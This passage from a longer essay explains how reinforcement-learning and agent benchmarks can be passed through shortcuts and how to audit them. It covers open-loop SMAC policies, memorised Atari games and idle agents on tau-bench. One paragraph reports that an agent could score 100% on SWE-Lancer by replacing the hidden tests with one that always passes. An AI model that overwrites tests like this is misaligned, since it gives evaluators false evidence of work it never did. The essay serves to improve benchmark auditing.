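### Winning without the intended tactic

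Even with a different opponent, the win rate is still the only evidence of how a team fought. In *HLSMAC*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that SMAC tests the control of individual units and that win rates give too little information about strategy. They built 12 StarCraft II scenarios around classical Chinese stratagems and expected most existing methods to fail unless they used the intended stratagem. But the RIIT algorithm won 93% of battles in a scenario designed around a surprise attack by burrowing units, and recordings showed that it had not used the stratagem.

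Hong and colleagues therefore added five measures:

- *Target proximity frequency* records how often allied units come within a set distance of an important enemy target, such as a base.
- *Target directional alignment* measures progress towards that target. If **t** is the straight path from a unit's start to the target and **v** is the unit's overall movement, the score is **v** · **t** / |**t**|². It is 1 for a unit that ends at the target and 0.5 for one that stops halfway along the path.
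- *Ability utilisation frequency* counts the special abilities that a team uses per battle.
- *Critical target damage* gives the damage to important targets as a share of their health.
- *Unit survival rate* is the share of the team's units still alive at the end.

These measures show some differences that win rates do not. In one scenario, human experts lower a barrier once and raise it once to trap the enemy, while trained teams usually do so hundreds of times. But, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, a count cannot show whether a team used an ability for the right reason.

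They also report that the measures had strong explanatory power, with an R² of at least 0.6, in 44.4% of valid combinations of measure and scenario. R² is the share of variation that a statistical model accounts for, here apparently variation in win rate. This is an odd test for measures meant to show what win rates miss, because a measure that predicted the win rate perfectly would add no new information.

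### What the remedies cost

The built-in AI's one great advantage as an opponent is that it stays the same. Win rates from papers that use the same game version and scenario therefore share a reference point, and switching to any other kind of opponent loses some of that comparability.

With SMAC-HARD, a score depends on the scripts and on how often each one appears. Researchers also choose different maps. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses 2s3z, 3s_vs_5z and 5m_vs_6m, none of which is among the six maps in *MARPO*. Results can differ even on the same map. After ten million steps on 2s_vs_1sc, the LDSA algorithm had a win rate of 44% in Deng and colleagues' experiments and 94% in those of Wu and colleagues, who averaged over the last two million steps.

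Against learning opponents, a team's win rate depends on which opponents it faces, and even the ranking can depend on which other teams take part. Suppose team A beats team B in 70% of battles, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each team averages 50% against the other two. If a fourth team joins that plays exactly like C, A's average falls to 43%, B's rises to 57% and C's stays at 50%, although none of the three has changed how it plays.

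Paired training also takes far more computing time. Eight algorithms form 36 pairings, counting each algorithm against itself. With seven scenarios and five runs, that makes 1,260 training runs, compared with 280 against a single script. Adding a ninth algorithm takes another 315 runs instead of 35. A fixed pool of trained opponents needs less computing and gives papers a common reference point again, if everyone uses the same saved teams. But researchers can tune their algorithms to beat that pool, just as they could with the original script.

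## How to audit a benchmark's success criterion

Ellis and colleagues took away the agents' observations, Tessera and colleagues replaced the agents' partners, and Deng and colleagues changed the enemy's script. Each experiment removed something the agents supposedly needed and tested whether they still succeeded. This method works for other benchmarks too.

### The procedure

1. State the ability that a high score should demonstrate. "Coordination" is too vague to test, but "adjusting to what teammates do during the battle" is specific enough.
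2. Name the information or behaviour that this ability requires. For example, an agent cannot adjust to teammates it knows nothing about.
3. Build a policy that cannot have it, and check every input for leaks. SMAC's action mask told supposedly open-loop agents which enemies were in range.
4. Train this restricted policy as hard as the full one, with several algorithms.
5. Report both scores for every task, along with the score of a policy that acts at random.
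6. If the restricted policy does well, change the task in a way that should make it fail, and train both policies again.

Training a policy "as hard" means giving it the same number of steps and runs, and putting as much effort into tuning it. Several algorithms are necessary because one may miss a winning policy that another finds, as open-loop MAPPO did on 2c_vs_64zg.

Auditors should report the best restricted policy they find, but the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out the same bias in tests of Atari-playing agents and recommends evaluating the chosen agent a second time.

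### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether winning a scenario requires agents to act on their observations. The full policy wins 95% of its battles. A restricted policy that knows only the timestep and the agent's identity wins 90%, and a random policy wins none. (These numbers are invented.)

The 90-point gap between the restricted and random policies shows that the battle is not trivial. The restricted policy learned something useful without observations.

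The full policy beats the restricted one by only five points, and that gap may be due to chance. If each policy was scored on 32 battles, randomness in the battles alone gives the gap a standard error of about 6.6 points. With 1,000 battles each, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, but the full policy may still have won more often because its training went better, rather than because observations were necessary.

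No future team can beat the restricted policy by more than ten points on this scenario, so the scenario leaves little room to measure progress in using observations. If one paper reports a win rate of 80% and the next reports 88%, the improvement is not evidence that the second team uses observations better, because a team can exceed both win rates without observations.

The two policies may win in completely different ways, and the full policy might lose every battle if someone suddenly hid its observations, so we can't conclude that observations account for only 5/95 of its success. Hiding observations from a trained policy tests whether that policy relies on them, but researchers have to train a new policy without observations to find out whether the task requires them.

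Other results would support different conclusions:

| Full | Restricted | Random | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0% | Winning takes learning but hardly any observation |
| 95% | 90% | 88% | Almost any behaviour wins, so the task is too easy to show much |
| 95% | 10% | 0% | Observations probably matter, if the restricted policy was trained as hard |
| 12% | 10% | 0% | Neither policy learned much, so the comparison is uninformative |

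Suppose the researchers now randomise the starting positions, and the full policy's win rate drops to 70% while the restricted policy's drops to 15%. Observations very probably matter in the new version, but agents might still be ignoring their teammates. To test that, the researchers could train a policy that sees enemies but not teammates. If it wins 67% of its games, agents can do nearly as well without seeing their teammates, so the scenario is still a poor test of whether agents adjust to one another.

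### Memorised Atari games

Researchers had found a similar problem in single-agent learning before SMAC existed. The Arcade Learning Environment tests agents' general competence on dozens of Atari 2600 games. In the original version, almost every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions.

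The Brute is an algorithm built to exploit deterministic games. It records every sequence of actions it tries, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, a single try gives a sequence's exact score. Machado and colleagues report that in an earlier study the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

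Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A plan that needs 20 changes of action, each at an exact step, then runs on time only about once in 300 attempts (0.75²⁰). An agent that watches the screen can notice a delay and correct for it.

The table compares the Brute with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from images of the screen. The figures are average game scores after 50 million frames of play.

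| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Sticky actions cut the Brute's score by at least 62% on every game, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. This result fit one of Machado and colleagues' aims, which was to leave the games no harder for agents that did not rely on determinism. SMACv2 did not separate the two kinds of agent in this way, because closed-loop teams also won far less often on it than on SMAC.

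A restricted policy's failure can prove very little. In the deterministic version of Freeway, DQN averaged 32.2, so some fixed sequence of actions must score at least that much, but the Brute scored only 1.1.

Machado and colleagues also considered randomising only the start of each game, for example by making the agent wait for a random number of steps. They warned that the game would remain deterministic after that, and that methods like the Brute would still do well. SMACv2 is less exposed to this problem because it has far more possible starts and keeps SMAC's randomness during battles. But the warning applies to any benchmark that picks from a short list of starting positions.

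A deterministic benchmark can even rank agents in the wrong order. Machado and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of two versions of an Atari-playing method, one that memorised and one trained with random disturbances. The memorising version scored higher in the deterministic games but did significantly worse once the games included mild randomness.

### Adding information instead of removing it

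An auditor can also give agents more information and check whether they do better. Tao and colleagues used this approach to choose single-agent tasks in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They kept a task only if agents with more information about the state scored higher than agents with less, with other factors roughly equal. If extra information doesn't help, a better memory for past observations is unlikely to help either.

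Tao and colleagues' version of Battleship shows how to choose the comparison. The ordinary agent learns only whether its last shot hit a ship. An agent with perfect memory sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, and an agent with full information also sees the ships. Full information sets too high a standard, because no amount of memory can reveal a ship that the agent has not yet hit. Better memory could close only the gap between the ordinary agent and the one with perfect memory. The benchmark's own upper reference score comes from a separately calculated strategy that makes the best use of past shots.

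They then trained three algorithms with memory on every task, with 30 runs each. All three generally scored between the agents with less information and those with more, as one would expect if memory made up for some of the missing information.

The same paper shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. In simulated robot tasks where agents normally see the positions and speeds of their joints, recurrent agents that saw only part of this information, such as the positions, did better more often than not than memoryless agents that saw all of it. The recurrent network evidently helped in some way other than by supplying missing information. In other tasks, the number of simulations run in parallel and the width of the network also changed the results considerably. Tao and colleagues therefore used the same settings for every algorithm within each task.

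They left out one maze because it was too hard for the algorithms they tested. When no agent learns a task, the scores cannot be used to tell whether extra information would help, which is the problem in the last row of the worked example's table. For SMAC-style battles, the equivalent test is to let agents see everything their teammates see. *AgentMixer* ran a similar test in SMACv2, giving agents the full state during play, and found little improvement.

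### Agents that do nothing

Some benchmarks for language-model agents can be passed by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's rules. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The agent should refuse these, and the benchmark marks the task as passed if the company's database is unchanged at the end.

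An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that replies by printing all the data passes 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing.

GPT-4o may still be more useful than the idle agent, because its 35% may include many tasks that require action, all of which the idle agent fails. The fairest comparison would leave out the tasks that the idle agent passes and report GPT-4o's score on the other 62%. SMAC researchers can similarly report each scenario separately, so that a scenario that open-loop teams win doesn't raise the average.

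Repeating the test does not expose the idle agent either. A stricter version of τ-bench's score counts a task only if the agent passes it on every one of several attempts. This tends to lower the score of an agent whose behaviour varies, but an agent that always does nothing still gets 38%.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates that the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. SMAC's problem is mainly with task validity, since teams scored as winning do destroy the enemy.

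Their checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. No such results had been reported for OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, or KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors. This check takes far less work than an open-loop experiment because the agent needs no training. It is also weaker, because an idle team in SMAC would lose every battle that requires it to attack, and those losses would not show whether a team could win by following a fixed timetable of actions.

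### Shortcuts that nobody tests

An audit can rule out only the shortcuts that someone thought to test for. The open-loop test, for instance, could not have revealed that a team was winning by exploiting the enemy's script, because such a team needs its observations as much as a skilful team does.

Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that does nothing scores 0%, as it should, on BIRD, a test of writing database queries. But they also estimate that about 12% of BIRD's reference answers are incorrect, a fault that testing an idle agent could not reveal. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, they found that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by replacing the hidden tests with one that always passes. Finding this flaw required checking what the agent could overwrite.

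Reading records of what successful agents did can reveal shortcuts nobody anticipated. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to search for an efficient sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any 16 items in order. The task's files pointed to a published network with 60 comparisons, and the agent reproduced it and received full marks. The paper suggests using a new problem whose answer is not public.

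Some auditors now use language models for this work. In *TestJack* (2026), one model examines code that has passed a benchmark's official tests and writes new tests to expose any faults. A second model checks which of these tests are fair, given the original instructions, and a third looks in advance for requirements that the official tests don't check. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to inspect a task's instructions, its tests and an agent's answer for faults in the benchmark rather than the agent. This makes a wider search practical, but the auditing model may miss the same things as the people who wrote the tests.

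The choice of cases also limits what an audit can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs from five benchmarks that had all been scored as failures, so it can estimate how often a benchmark wrongly fails an agent but not how often it wrongly passes one. Restricted policies can reveal undeserved successes, but not undeserved failures.

An audit that finds nothing can also be hard to interpret. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) looked for defects in simulated services by following the benchmarks' own reference solutions. When these showed no effect, the auditors could not tell whether the defects were harmless or the reference solutions had missed them, so they built sequences designed to reach the defects. In one test, they added a command to 1,120 reference solutions to suspend a customer's phone line just before the step that topped up its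 data. Researchers auditing SMAC could likewise write a timetable by hand when training fails to find one.

### What researchers did with the SMAC result

Some papers since 2023 still rely on the original SMAC, but no survey seems to have counted them. The review by Gorsane and colleagues ends in 2022.

*Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on SMAC and on MPE's particle tasks. The method controls only some members of a team, and the others vary in number and behaviour. A fixed sequence of actions may work less well there than in ordinary SMAC, because the same sequence has to suit different teammates. The paper reports that its method generally did better than POAM, the only earlier algorithm designed for this problem. To find out whether that success depends on adapting to teammates, one could train the same method without letting its agents see them.

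It can still be reasonable to use SMAC. Wu and colleagues present *MARPO* mainly as a way to learn from fewer training battles. If it reaches the same win rate as MAPPO in half the time, it is more efficient, even on a scenario that an open-loop policy can win. The open-loop result undermines only the claim that the faster method has learned better coordination.

Some researchers now test on several benchmarks, which protects against a shortcut that works on only one of them. *MARPO*, for example, uses SMAC, SMAC-HARD, SMACv2 and Google Research Football, a simulated football game. The protection is limited here because three of the four are StarCraft battles against scripted enemies. A method could also find a different shortcut on each benchmark, so each one still needs its own audit.

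Open-loop baselines appear to be much rarer than new benchmarks, although Tessera and colleagues did train blind agents. In *Two-Bridge*, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) describe SMAC as close to saturation and argue that win rates can hide differences in how teams fight. In their own StarCraft benchmark, five Marines must cross a map divided by a cliff, then destroy the enemy or reach a beacon to win. The starting positions vary so that agents "cannot rely on a fixed route". But every algorithm they evaluated received the ordinary observations, so they did not test this claim on agents with restricted observations.

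An open-loop team, which acts without observing anything, might often win the basic version because the number of possible starts is small. The Marines begin in one of three regions on the left, and the enemies and the beacon occupy two of three regions on the right, which makes only 18 arrangements. A single Marine at the beacon is enough to win, so the team could split up and visit all three regions on the right. This plan could also fail, because the enemies would probably kill some of the Marines on the way and the routes would have to work from different starting regions. Panda and colleagues could test it by training an open-loop team.

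*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann et al., 2026) cites the finding that policies can win many SMAC tasks while ignoring their observations. The paper's own game is deterministic once the map, teams and starting positions are set. It includes eight puzzles in which a team that has almost lost must win within five to ten steps, and each has a known winning sequence of actions. If the scripted opponent does not act randomly, replaying that sequence would solve the puzzle every time.

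Hawili and colleagues guard against memorisation by keeping the puzzles out of training rather than by adding randomness. They bar agents that trained on the puzzles from official results, and none of the systems they tested solved one. The rule is a reasonable defence as long as entrants obey it. Sticky actions don't depend on entrants' honesty, because a memorised sequence would usually fail even for an agent that had practised it.

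Hawili and colleagues also compare their benchmark with 16 others on 22 features, including replay viewers, scripted opponents and tools for testing agents with new partners, but not a baseline with restricted observations. Such a baseline needs only a modest amount of compute because it has to be run only once per benchmark. Training two open-loop algorithms on SMAC's 14 scenarios, with five runs each, would take 140 runs. Later papers that used the same game version and settings could then report the open-loop score next to their own.
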